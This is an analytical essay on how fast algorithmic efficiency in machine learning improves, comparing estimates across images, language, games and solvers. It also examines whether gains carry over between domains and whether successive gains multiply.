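Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 language study, reviewed the evidence in the Epoch AI essay of February 2026. His table lists his own earlier result as a 3-fold gain a year, though updated data has widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is also 3-fold, with an interval of 2-fold to 40-fold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets somewhat higher rates from a capability index. Ho also cites a direct comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model that used about as much training compute but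 does much better on a broad exam benchmark. The difference suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year is higher than most of the pre-training estimates, partly because it is meant to include post-training. He stresses that the guess is loose and might change from one day to the next. There is very little public data on post-training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a post-training figure of 3-fold a year, but calls it informal and gives no reasoning.

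Prices provide a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running models that reach a given benchmark score. Among open models, and after adjusting for falling hardware prices, it finds algorithmic gains of about 3-fold a year. But these are gains in the efficiency of running models, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them.

### Games

For Go, Hernandez and Brown compared AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, which came out about a year later. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The gain is therefore

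4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

The Dota 2 estimate compares two OpenAI training runs. The first produced OpenAI Five, which beat the professional team OG. Two months later, a new version trained from scratch reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute.

The Dota result is hard to attribute to better algorithms. The original training lasted ten months, during which patches changed the game about every two weeks and OpenAI kept modifying the network. The second run used the final network design and game version from the start. Part of the saving must come from not having to adapt to these changes, and Hernandez and Brown say that this part is hard to determine.

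Neither figure is a long-run rate. Fivefold every two months would compound to more than 15,000-fold a year, which is implausible. In both cases one research group was improving its own recent system, and a first attempt often leaves easy efficiency gains for the second. Hernandez and Brown say the game figures belong to a different regime and use them more carefully. They point out that if efficiency improved only another 3-fold in Go and 5-fold in Dota over the next five years, both would still outpace image classification. The arithmetic is correct, but they had no measurements for those five years.

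Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, counted how many steps of experience reinforcement learning systems, which learn by acting and receiving rewards, need to reach a given score. He read these counts off the training curves in published papers. For a set of 57 Atari games, the experience needed to match DQN's median score halved every 11 months. For matching three stronger systems, the halving times were 10, 15 and 18 months.

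For simulated robots, the time it took to halve the experience needed for training depended heavily on the task. When the program received exact positions and speeds, halving times ranged from 5 to 24 months and averaged 11. When it worked from images, they ranged from 4 to 9 months and averaged 5, though this record starts only in 2018. Dorner notes that if one of these trends continued for six and a half years, a simulated walker would learn from a single step of experience, which is almost certainly impossible.

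These figures can't go into a formula for effective compute, because a method can save experience by using more FLOP. For example, researchers made Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, more than ten times as sample-efficient by letting it learn more from each step, without changing its basic design. One version used 32 times as much compute per step, so if it saved exactly tenfold in experience, total compute roughly tripled. Dorner says that most of the improvements he studied added much less compute than this, but he did not calculate a rate in FLOP.

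### Longer records from classical computing

Because deep learning is young, researchers sometimes study older fields to see how efficiency changes over decades. Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covered areas such as chess, Go, physics simulation and factoring. As Hernandez and Brown summarise it, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Many of the estimates relied heavily on judgement. In chess and Go, for instance, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware should help and attributed the remaining improvement to software. She suggested treating the results as optimistic because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

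The cleanest long series is for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation that businesses use for tasks such as scheduling. Commercial solvers have dated releases, so researchers can run old and new versions on the same computer. On a benchmark of 1,892 problems, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of roughly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from hardware.

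Hernandez and Brown caution that the head of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers, designed the benchmark and did the analysis. They also note that the test stopped any solver after 30,000 seconds, which makes the early solvers look better and the gain look smaller. They add that they know of no related field where more progress was measured over the period.

Later gains were much slower. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* describes a 2022 study by Koch and colleagues that compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020. It found a 50-fold gain for mixed-integer problems, a doubling time of about 41 months, which is three times as long as in the earlier series. For ordinary linear programs the gain was only 9-fold. Ho and colleagues note that the biggest change in this period was in problems that solvers previously could not handle at all, and a speed ratio leaves most of that out. The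 measured rate therefore depends on the years and problems included, even within one field.

Fields with no progress also rarely get a study of their own. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites Sherry and Thompson, who surveyed more than a hundred families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all.

### The rates side by side

The table converts each estimate to a doubling time. A doubling time of T months is a 2^(12/T)-fold gain per year, so 16 months means 1.7-fold and 8 months means 2.8-fold.

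| Task | Source | Period | What they counted | Doubling time | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | FLOP | 16 months | none given |
| Image classification | *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2012–2022 | FLOP | 9 months | 4 to 25 months (95%) |
| Translation | Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | FLOP | 6 months | none given |
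| Text prediction | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | FLOP, from parameters and data | 8 months | 5 to 14 months (95%), later 2 to 21 |
| Language benchmarks, catch-up | Scher | 2023–2025 | Pre-training FLOP | 3 months | 1.6 to 12 months (80%, around his overall guess) |
| Language models, best guess | Epoch AI | As of February 2026 | All training FLOP | 3.6 months | 2 to 12 months (80%) |
| Go | Hernandez and Brown | 1 year | FLOP | 4 months | none given |
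| Dota 2 | Hernandez and Brown | 2 months | FLOP | 25 days | none given |
| Atari games | Dorner | 2015–2020 | Steps of experience | 11 months | 10 to 18 months across targets |
| Simulated robots, exact state | Dorner | To 2020 | Steps of experience | 11 months | 5 to 24 months across tasks |
| Simulated robots, images | Dorner | 2018–2020 | Steps of experience | 5 months | 4 to 9 months across tasks |
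| Mixed-integer programming | Hernandez and Brown | 21 years | Solving time on fixed hardware | 13 months | none given |
| Mixed-integer programming | Koch and colleagues | About 2001–2020 | Solving time | about 41 months | none given |

The table provides only weak evidence that efficiency improves faster in language than in images, or that it improves fastest in games.

### Are the differences real?

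In these studies, the estimated doubling time for efficiency depends at least as much on the method as on the domain. For image classification, a study based on a fixed target gives 16 months, while one based on a fitted formula gives 9. A study of text that uses a similar formula gives 8 months, so the gap between images and language almost disappears when the method is the same.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that their rate for images is faster than Hernandez and Brown's because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Their own appendix doesn't support this very well. It lists the halving time of required compute for five target accuracies, measured by whether the network's single best guess is right:

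| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The appendix lists AlexNet's accuracy as about 63 percent, and the halving time in this table for that level is about 7.7 months rather than 16. Most of the roughly tenfold variation comes from the last row, where the target is at the limit of what the best models could reach without extra data. For ordinary targets, the choice of threshold changes the rate by less than half, so the gap between 9 and 16 months needs another explanation.

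Erdil and Besiroglu's second explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software libraries, which hides part of the progress. But faster libraries mainly help a chip do more operations per second and don't reduce the number of operations, so they should matter only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from training time.

Tuning is a more likely source of error. When Hernandez and Brown first trained the newer networks, many reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly pass 31, just after the standard recipe cuts the learning rate by a factor of ten. They replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency 2-fold to 4-fold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. If the new schedule helped ShuffleNet v2 that much, its 25-fold gain would be only 6-fold to 12-fold without it,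 and the doubling time over six years would be 20 to 27 months instead of about 16. But nobody had designed or tuned the newer networks to reach a low accuracy quickly, and more tuning would have raised their measured efficiency further.

The point at which AlexNet's training stopped matters less. After 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy, 0.3 points below its final result. Had its developers stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold. That is about half a doubling fewer out of five and a half, which lengthens the doubling time by a month or two. An error of this size has little effect on a doubling time measured over many years, but it would greatly change one measured over a single year.

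The estimates also cover different years and measure different things, so the difference between 3-fold a year before 2023 and 16-fold a year after it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. The earlier figure concerns loss in pre-training, and the later one concerns benchmark scores after post-training, often with help from larger models' outputs. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace within their own data, only a split at the start of 2017 showed a pronounced difference. They do not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

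The long-run rates for images and language are statistically indistinguishable, but this is not evidence that they are equal. The interval for the doubling time in images, 4 to 25 months, contains both the 16-month figure and the whole original interval for text. Over six years, a doubling time of 16 months yields a 23-fold gain, and one of 9 months yields a 256-fold gain. The ends of the interval yield gains of about 7-fold and 260,000-fold. A forecaster could therefore use the same multiplier for both domains, or very different ones, without contradicting the data.

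### Whitfill's objection

All of this assumes that the fitted formulas measure efficiency gains correctly. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions this assumption for the language study by Ho and colleagues. Their formula makes efficiency depend only on the year, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. But some are ahead of others, and a laboratory probably chooses how much data and compute to use partly based on how good its algorithms are.

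Whitfill simplifies the formula by keeping only the data term:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − β_year × year − β × ε

Here ε is the laboratory's unobserved advantage over that year's average, and the rate of progress is β_year / β. If laboratories with better algorithms feel less need to collect huge datasets, the models with the most data will tend to have worse algorithms. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and progress looks too fast. If the best laboratories also have the most data, the estimate of β is too high and progress looks too slow.

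Some evidence supports the first possibility. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means they overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two numbers could differ for many reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. He also ran simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality lowered the estimated rate to 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 percent.

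In the Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating for his paper, but the full correction is hard to believe. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn 3-fold a year into 1.13-fold a year, or about 3-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The MIT experiments found a larger gain than that from the transformer alone, even in tiny models. A moderate bias in either direction is quite possible, and the published intervals don't allow for it.

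Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate from published models, including the nine-month figure for images. Retraining old and new networks, as Hernandez and Brown did for most of theirs, avoids the problem but again requires choices about targets and tuning.

### Do algorithms and resources contribute equally?

In the blog post *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, Erdil observes that improvement in different fields often splits about evenly between using more resources and using them better. If this pattern holds, the exact rates are less important. His examples include image classification from 2012 to 2022, where algorithms contributed 40 percent of the improvement and compute and data contributed 60 percent. He also cites economic growth in China and India, where capital and productivity have contributed similar amounts.

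He offers a tentative explanation. Suppose that performance is a product of several factors and that people divide a growing budget among them so as to improve as fast as possible. In long-run equilibrium each factor grows at the rate

growth of factor = r × growth of budget

where r measures how much the factor improves in response to sustained investment. Two factors then contribute equally if their values of r are equal. Erdil says that there is no good reason to expect this in advance, so the model mostly restates the puzzle in other terms.

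Estimates of how much software contributes to progress also vary, both within and between domains. For chess, Erdil estimates that a modern program on 1997 hardware would be rated about 500 points higher than the programs of that time, and that moving it to 2015 hardware would add another 400. But his paper with Besiroglu cites a chess study that found hardware about twice as important as software. For images, the same paper attributes 25 to 71 percent of the gains to algorithms, depending on which two models are compared. For language, Ho and colleagues attribute only 5 to 40 percent of the gains to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets.

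A rule this imprecise can support the claim that algorithms usually matter, but it can't determine an efficiency multiplier. If physical compute has grown a millionfold and algorithms account for 50 percent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, the efficiency multiplier is also a million. At 40 percent it is 10,000, and at 30 percent it is about 370.

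## How much of a gain carries over to another domain

Two domains can improve at the same rate for unrelated reasons. Studies that fit a formula to published results find that efficiency doubles about every nine months in image classification and every eight in text prediction. But in Hernandez and Brown's measurements, the gain in image classification came from better convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, while the gain in translation came from the transformer. The better convolutional networks might not have helped translation at all. Testing whether a gain carries over requires making the same change in both domains and measuring the efficiency multiplier in each.

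### A measure of portability

Portability is the share of a gain that reappears in a second domain. Because multipliers compound, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

portability from X to Y = ln(multiplier in Y) / ln(multiplier in X)

Suppose a change cuts the compute needed for image classification 4-fold and for translation 2-fold. Its portability from images to translation is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. Half of the gain carried over, because a 4-fold gain is two doublings and the translation gain is one. A value of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative value means the change made training in the second domain less efficient. A value above 1 means the second domain gained more than the first.

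For large gains, the exact portability matters a great deal. A 25-fold gain in one domain becomes a 5-fold gain in another at a portability of 0.5, but only about a 2-fold gain at 0.25.

The ratio depends on direction, so in the example the portability from translation to images is 2. It is unreliable when the first multiplier is close to 1, because a small measurement error then changes the ratio a lot. It also mixes the effects of domain and scale unless both experiments use similar amounts of compute. In the earlier illustration with LSTMs and transformers, the same formula gave an 800-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 14,000-fold gain at 10²³. The portability from the larger runs to the smaller ones is then 0.7, even though the invention suits both domains equally well.

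### The ingredients of the ImageNet gain

Hernandez and Brown credit five ingredients for the ImageNet gain and call them "relatively task-agnostic". They ran a few experiments on individual components but mostly relied on indirect evidence, including what each network's designers said had helped. They warn that designers have an incentive to emphasise whatever is new.

| Ingredient | Evidence of its size | Does it depend on image structure? |
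|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 14-fold for one accuracy target | No. It rescales the numbers inside a network |
| Residual connections | No separate figure | No. They add a layer's input to its output |
| Sparser convolutions | 4.3-fold, from GoogLeNet's gain over AlexNet | Largely. A convolution assumes that neighbouring points belong together |
| Appropriate scaling | 2.1-fold, from shrinking ResNet-50 | Partly. The rule sets depth, width and image resolution together |
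| Architecture search | 1.8-fold, from EfficientNet's gain over ShuffleNet | The search procedure doesn't, but the design it finds may |

The last column is a judgement about how each technique works, and a technique that could run anywhere might still help in only one domain. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) partly tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* by trying techniques similar to several of these in language models. They started from a transformer with 223 million parameters and changed one thing at a time, keeping the other settings fixed and either the parameter count or the number of operations roughly constant. They trained each version on web text, then trained it further on SuperGLUE (a set of comprehension tests), summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version from scratch to translate English into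 German.

Normalization does well in this test. Hernandez and Brown could not get a ShuffleNet to learn without it, and suspected that they would have needed to choose the network's starting values very carefully. When Fedus and colleagues replaced the transformer's normalization with Fixup, a method of that kind, the loss on web text rose from 1.84 to 2.07 and the SuperGLUE score fell from 71.7 to 58.6. But the translation score fell only from 26.6 to 26.3. The transformer also normalizes differently from an image classifier, so the idea of normalizing has carried over better than the specific method behind the 14-fold figure.

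A sparse type of convolution used in efficient image classifiers such as MobileNet did badly when it replaced attention in the transformer. The two versions with this change had a higher loss on web text, and their translation scores fell to 24.7 and 17.0. This is a harsh test, since ShuffleNet used sparse convolutions to replace denser ones, not attention. Language models can benefit from another form of sparsity. Two mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, lowered the loss to 1.79 and 1.76 with about the same number of operations.

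The nearest equivalent for architecture search is the Evolved Transformer, a design that a search program found for language. It raised the SuperGLUE score by two points, left the translation score unchanged and cut the summarisation score from 17.8 to 10.8. Such a design can evidently fail to carry over even between language tasks.

The claim that the ingredients are task-agnostic is convincing for normalization and residual connections, but much weaker for the specific designs behind the rest of the gain. Hernandez and Brown suggest crediting sparsity with a factor of at least 4.3 in ShuffleNet's 25-fold gain, which leaves a factor of at most 5.8 for normalization and residual connections. If those two carried over to another domain in full and sparse convolutions not at all, the portability would be at most ln 5.8 / ln 25, or about 0.55. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that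 the separate gains multiply.

### Timing the same optimizer on different tasks

The best controlled evidence is about optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters at each training step. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), by George Dahl, Frank Schneider and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for them called AlgoPerf. It measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a set level of performance on tasks that include image classification, speech recognition, translation, medical imaging and predicting molecular properties. Each task uses the same hardware, dataset and network for every optimizer, so only the training algorithm can make a difference.

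Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the results of the first AlgoPerf competition in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. The competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. In the main contest, each team provided one menu of settings for all tasks. The organisers tried five settings per task and kept the fastest, then repeated the process five times and took the median.

The two best entries were Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW. Distributed Shampoo accounts for how parameters interact, while most popular optimizers scale the adjustment to each parameter separately. Schedule-Free AdamW averages successive versions of the parameters, so users don't have to plan in advance how the learning rate should fall. The table shows the baseline optimizer's training time divided by each entry's, so 2 means that training took half as long.

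| Task | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Image classification, vision transformer | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | missed target | missed target |
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Properties of molecules | 2.3 | 1.4 |
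| Translation, transformer | 1.08 | 2.6 |
| Average | 1.39 | 1.36 |

The averages are the published reductions in training time, 28 and 27 percent, converted to multipliers. They are geometric means that treat a missed target as reached just as time ran out. The baseline also missed the ResNet-50 target, so that task counts as a tie.

The two optimizers have almost the same average but do well on different tasks. Shampoo more than halved the time needed to train the vision transformer but saved only 7 percent in translation, so its portability from images to translation is about 0.1. For Schedule-Free AdamW, that portability is about 2. Schedule-Free AdamW was slower than the baseline on both speech tasks, though only slightly on one of them, so its portability from images to speech is negative. A translation forecast based only on the image results would have been too high for Shampoo and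 too low for Schedule-Free AdamW.

The other entries were just as uneven. Five entries were each fastest on at least one task, and no entry reached the target on all eight.

Some of this variation has nothing to do with the domain. The two image tasks use the same photographs, yet Shampoo reliably reached the target with only one of the two networks. In the organisers' modified version of the translation task, which had a slightly different transformer and a somewhat easier target, Shampoo's multiplier was 1.4 instead of 1.08. If small changes to the network or target can change the result that much, a single pair of measurements can't establish how well a gain carries over between whole fields.

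AlgoPerf also measures time rather than FLOP. An optimizer that does more arithmetic per step can still finish sooner if it needs far fewer steps or makes better use of the chips, so its efficiency multiplier could be higher or lower than the figures in the table. These gains are small compared with the ImageNet gain. Larger inventions may carry over more evenly, but AlgoPerf provides no evidence for this.

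### One optimizer setting for nine tasks

A second round of results appeared in September 2026 in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026). This round added a language-modelling task and compared 13 entries under a stricter rule. Each entry had to use the same settings for all nine tasks, except for the number of examples per step.

An optimizer that speeds up training in one domain can do worse in others. AdEMAMix, which has a longer memory of past adjustments than AdamW, reached the language-modelling target 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned equivalent of AdamW. But it missed the targets for translation, click prediction and one of the speech tasks, all of which the AdamW equivalent reached.

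Some of these misses were narrow. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10 percent easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second. It was then twice as fast in language modelling and 1.7 times as fast in translation, which gives a portability of about 0.8. The portability from language modelling to speech was still between 0 and 0.1, and for MRI scans it was slightly negative. This fits the idea that gains carry over better between similar tasks, although the two entries differ in their settings as well as their method.

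Tuning has a large effect on how portable an optimizer looks. In a separate experiment, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks and scored them by speed relative to the time budget. With the best setting for each task, Muon, a recent optimizer that has become popular for language models, scored 1.97, and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, scored 1.51. With the best single setting for all the tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Muon is therefore about 30 percent faster on average for a developer who can afford to tune it for each domain, and slightly slower for one who can't. (Some of the scores rely on extrapolating unfinished runs.)

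### Changes to the transformer

Optimizers are only one source of progress. Fedus and colleagues tested dozens of published improvements to the transformer, mainly to learn why developers had ignored most of them, and found that most did not help. The details suggest a problem other than poor transfer between tasks, although the result is often taken as evidence of that.

The modifications that did help on one language task usually helped on the others. SwiGLU, for example, lowered the loss on web text from 1.84 to 1.79, raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 76.0 and raised the translation score from 26.6 to 27.0. There were exceptions, such as a modified form of attention that slightly improved translation but cut the SuperGLUE score to 54.3.

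More often, a published gain didn't appear at all when someone else implemented the change. Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the ordinary transformer. Most of the successful changes were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase Fedus and colleagues used.

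An overstated gain makes portability look too low. If a paper reports a 4-fold gain in one domain and the true gain is 2-fold, portability to a second domain will look like 0.5 even when the whole gain carries over. Only a study that measures the multipliers in both domains itself can avoid this problem.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They compared 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline of 1.2 billion parameters (their headline count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens of English text with the same settings, and ran the same 12 tests on each. To see how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline and two of the modified models three times each.

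After a correction for testing many modifications at once, only two were clearly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Five were clearly worse. Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed, so some modifications might do better if tuned individually.

Although all the tests are in English, a few of the modifications have also been used in other domains. LayerScale, which Touvron and colleagues introduced for image transformers in 2021, lowered the average test score by 0.9 points. Sandwich normalization, from a system that generates images from text, raised it by 0.5 points, but this gain was not statistically significant after the correction. QK-Norm, which stabilizes the attention calculation and also appears in work on very large vision transformers, raised the average by 0.5 points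 at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 3 billion. We can't calculate a portability ratio from these results because Zhao and colleagues measured scores after a fixed amount of training, not the compute saved. The results do show that a change that works well for images can help, hurt or make little difference in language.

The study also found that comparing losses alone can miss a large drop in test scores. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

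### From ImageNet to other photographs

Gains may not carry over reliably even within image classification. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated networks with ImageNet accuracies between 57 and 83 percent on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures or classifying satellite images. On several, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

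This matters for the 25-fold figure, which depends entirely on ImageNet. If a newer network is no better than an older one at recognising animals in camera-trap pictures, its lead on ImageNet is a poor guide to how much compute it would save on that task. The evidence is indirect, since Fang and colleagues compared accuracy, not the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. A newer network could be equally accurate and still take less compute to train.

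### Gains from better data

The Epoch AI essay raises a more basic doubt about whether gains carry over. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, which is the essay's best guess, it would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. But the two models' designs are too similar for such a gain to be plausible. The essay credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the progress comes from better data.

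Millidge points out that developers used to train on messy text from the web, and now use heavily processed, often artificial data that they choose for the tasks they care about. They also spend a lot on this data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

The argument is most persuasive on artificial data and distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, the language model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. This one technique cut training compute roughly 33-fold, provided that someone has already trained the larger model.

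Gains from training data probably carry over less than gains from an optimizer. An optimizer uses the signals that show which way to adjust each parameter, which every neural network trained in the usual way has, whereas a dataset contains information about particular subjects. Suppose a developer adds thousands of worked physics problems to a model's training data, and this cuts the compute needed to pass a physics exam 10-fold but the compute needed to pass a law exam only 1.2-fold. The portability from physics to law is then 0.08. Distillation has a similar limit, because it needs a larger model that is already good at the task.

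If Millidge is right, multipliers based on popular benchmarks probably overstate progress on tasks that developers have not targeted. The Epoch AI essay describes this risk as real but fairly small, because models also improve to some extent on tasks outside the benchmarks. It also argues that data probably doesn't explain all of the progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast gains.

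The contrast between data and algorithms isn't absolute either, because a method for filtering or generating data may work in many domains, even if developers have to pay for new data in each one. Fang and colleagues found that for some tasks, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) improved performance even when newer architectures did not. AlgoPerf can't measure how well data improvements carry over, because it fixes the dataset for each task.

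### Does a shared architecture make gains portable?

In 2012, image and language researchers used different kinds of network, and an improvement to one often had no counterpart in the other. Transformers are now common in both fields and in speech recognition. A better form of attention or normalization developed for one domain can be used in another, often with only small changes to the code. This is a strong reason to think gains carry over more easily than they did when Hernandez and Brown's series began.

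Muon's record supports this view and suggests that the architecture doesn't always have to match. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Schaipp in which Muon reached much lower losses than AdamW on diffusion models of physical systems (models that generate data by gradually removing noise). They also cite a 2026 comparison by Gorishniy and colleagues in which Muon performed most consistently across 17 tabular datasets. Both studies compare the quality of the finished models, so they show that Muon has an advantage in several domains but not that it saves the same amount of compute in each.

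Gains can differ even between tasks whose networks share an architecture. The AlgoPerf networks for translation and for one of the image tasks are both transformers, but Shampoo's multipliers on these two tasks were 1.08 and 2.1.

The transformer may not have brought the same gain in every domain. One entry in Kasimbeg and colleagues' competition, Generalized Adam, reached almost the same error on ImageNet with both networks, 22.6 percent for ResNet-50 and 22.7 percent for the vision transformer. Multiplying the published figures gives a training time of about 17 hours for the first and 18 for the second. So at this scale, switching to a transformer saved no time in image classification, while Hernandez and Brown put its gain in translation at 9-fold in one comparison and 61-fold in another. The organisers did not choose the two networks in order to compare them, and the transformer's advantage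 may grow with more compute and data. It also competed with LSTMs in translation, but in image classification it competed with convolutional networks that researchers had been improving for years.

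## Whether successive gains multiply

Anyone who quotes a doubling time assumes that gains compound. If developers triple training efficiency this year and again next year, an exponential trend implies a ninefold gain. After nine years at the same rate, the implied gain is nearly 20,000-fold. Even slight uncertainty about compounding therefore makes a long forecast much more uncertain.

In one situation the multiplication has to work. Let C_old, C_mid and C_new be the compute that three successive methods need to reach the same score on the same task. Then

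(C_old / C_mid) × (C_mid / C_new) = C_old / C_new

Successive efficiency gains multiply when every network is trained to the same accuracy, because the compute used by each intermediate network cancels. Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet series meets this condition, since every network in it reached AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet needed 2.6 times less than GoogLeNet, and the remaining steps to EfficientNet-b0 were gains of 1.9, 1.2 and 1.8 times. Apart from rounding, the five gains multiply to 44.

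If the two comparisons use different tasks or scores, C_mid has two values and no longer cancels. The product is also wrong if researchers measure the newest method against the oldest one and then multiply by the gain from an intermediate method.

### Overlap, replacement and synergy

Suppose a network spends three-quarters of its training on examples it has already learned. One team finds a way to skip them, which is a 4-fold gain. Another team finds a different way to skip the same examples, also a 4-fold gain. A developer who adopts both still gets a 4-fold gain, not 16-fold, because both methods remove the same waste.

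A similar error occurs when one architecture replaces another. Suppose researchers make LSTMs three times as efficient with tricks that work only on LSTMs, and someone then invents a transformer that is six times as efficient as the original LSTM. The total gain is sixfold, not the 18-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. The transformer is only twice as efficient as the improved LSTM, so a paper that compares it with the original LSTM reports a figure that already includes the earlier threefold gain.

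Combined gains can also exceed the product of the separate gains. If one part of a network takes 40 percent of the operations, making that part three times as efficient gives an overall gain of 1.36, and making the rest twice as efficient gives 1.43. The product is 1.95, but the two changes together give 2.3. Some changes work only as a pair. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the open language model OLMo 2, reports an example in which the normalization step was moved and another was added inside the attention calculation. Neither change gave good results alone, but together they made training more stable.

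*Mamba* (2023), which introduces an alternative to the transformer, includes a test where gains come close to multiplying. The experiment made three parts of the design depend on the input, first one at a time and then all together. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from 10.93 to 10.15, 9.98 and 9.81 with the single changes, and to 8.71 with all three. If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, the single changes are equivalent to roughly 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 times as much compute. These multiply to about 10, while the joint gain is about 7. Subtracting a floor from the loss brings the two figures closer. The joint gain is slightly smaller than the separate ones imply, although the paper describes the combination as synergy.

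### The case of batch normalization

*Batch Normalization* (2015), by Ioffe and Szegedy, reports that the technique let the best ImageNet network of the time match its earlier accuracy with 7 percent of the training steps. Hernandez and Brown cite this as a 14-fold saving in compute and list it as one contributor to the 44-fold total they measured. Multiplying 14 by their figures for sparsity, scaling and architecture search (4.3, 2.1 and 1.8) gives about 230, five times that total, even without counting residual connections.

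The main problem is that the 14-fold and 44-fold gains refer to different accuracy targets. Ioffe and Szegedy measured their gain at the accuracy of Inception, a much better network than AlexNet. At AlexNet's accuracy there is far less training to save. GoogLeNet, which Hernandez and Brown class as a design from before batch normalization, needed only 8 passes through the photographs to match AlexNet. A 14-fold saving would reduce this to about 0.6 of a pass, so the network would have to match AlexNet before seeing every photograph once. No network in the series needed fewer than 4 passes.

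The size of the gain also depends on what else is in the network. Adding batch normalization to Inception gave a 14-fold gain. Removing it from ShuffleNet gives no finite multiplier, because Hernandez and Brown couldn't get the network to learn without it. They sensibly conclude that normalization deserves "some meaningful portion" of the credit but don't assign it a number.

### Nesov's farm

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that most algorithmic progress does not compound. He imagines a farm that grows ten times as many apples in 2022, ten times as many oranges in 2023 and ten times as many pears in 2024. If the farm started with 100 tonnes of each, its total harvest grew from 300 tonnes to 3,000, a tenfold increase rather than the thousandfold increase that multiplying the three gains would give. The yearly increases that can be multiplied are those in the total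 harvest, which grew 4-fold in the first year, 1.75-fold in the second and 1.43-fold in the third.

Nesov thinks most improvements help only with the models and benchmarks of their time. A better way of preparing training text may stop helping once larger models need more text. Post-training data that lets weak models score well on a popular benchmark may add little to the abilities of stronger ones. Every later model, by contrast, can use cheaper computation. He accepts that some algorithmic gains last, such as mixture of experts, but thinks their combined effect is a modest factor.

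His main evidence is a chart in *Mamba* that compares an ordinary transformer with an improved one called Transformer++. Nesov reads a gain of about 5-fold from the chart, or 1.3-fold a year over the six years since the original transformer. A gain of 3-fold a year would have compounded to 729-fold over the same period.

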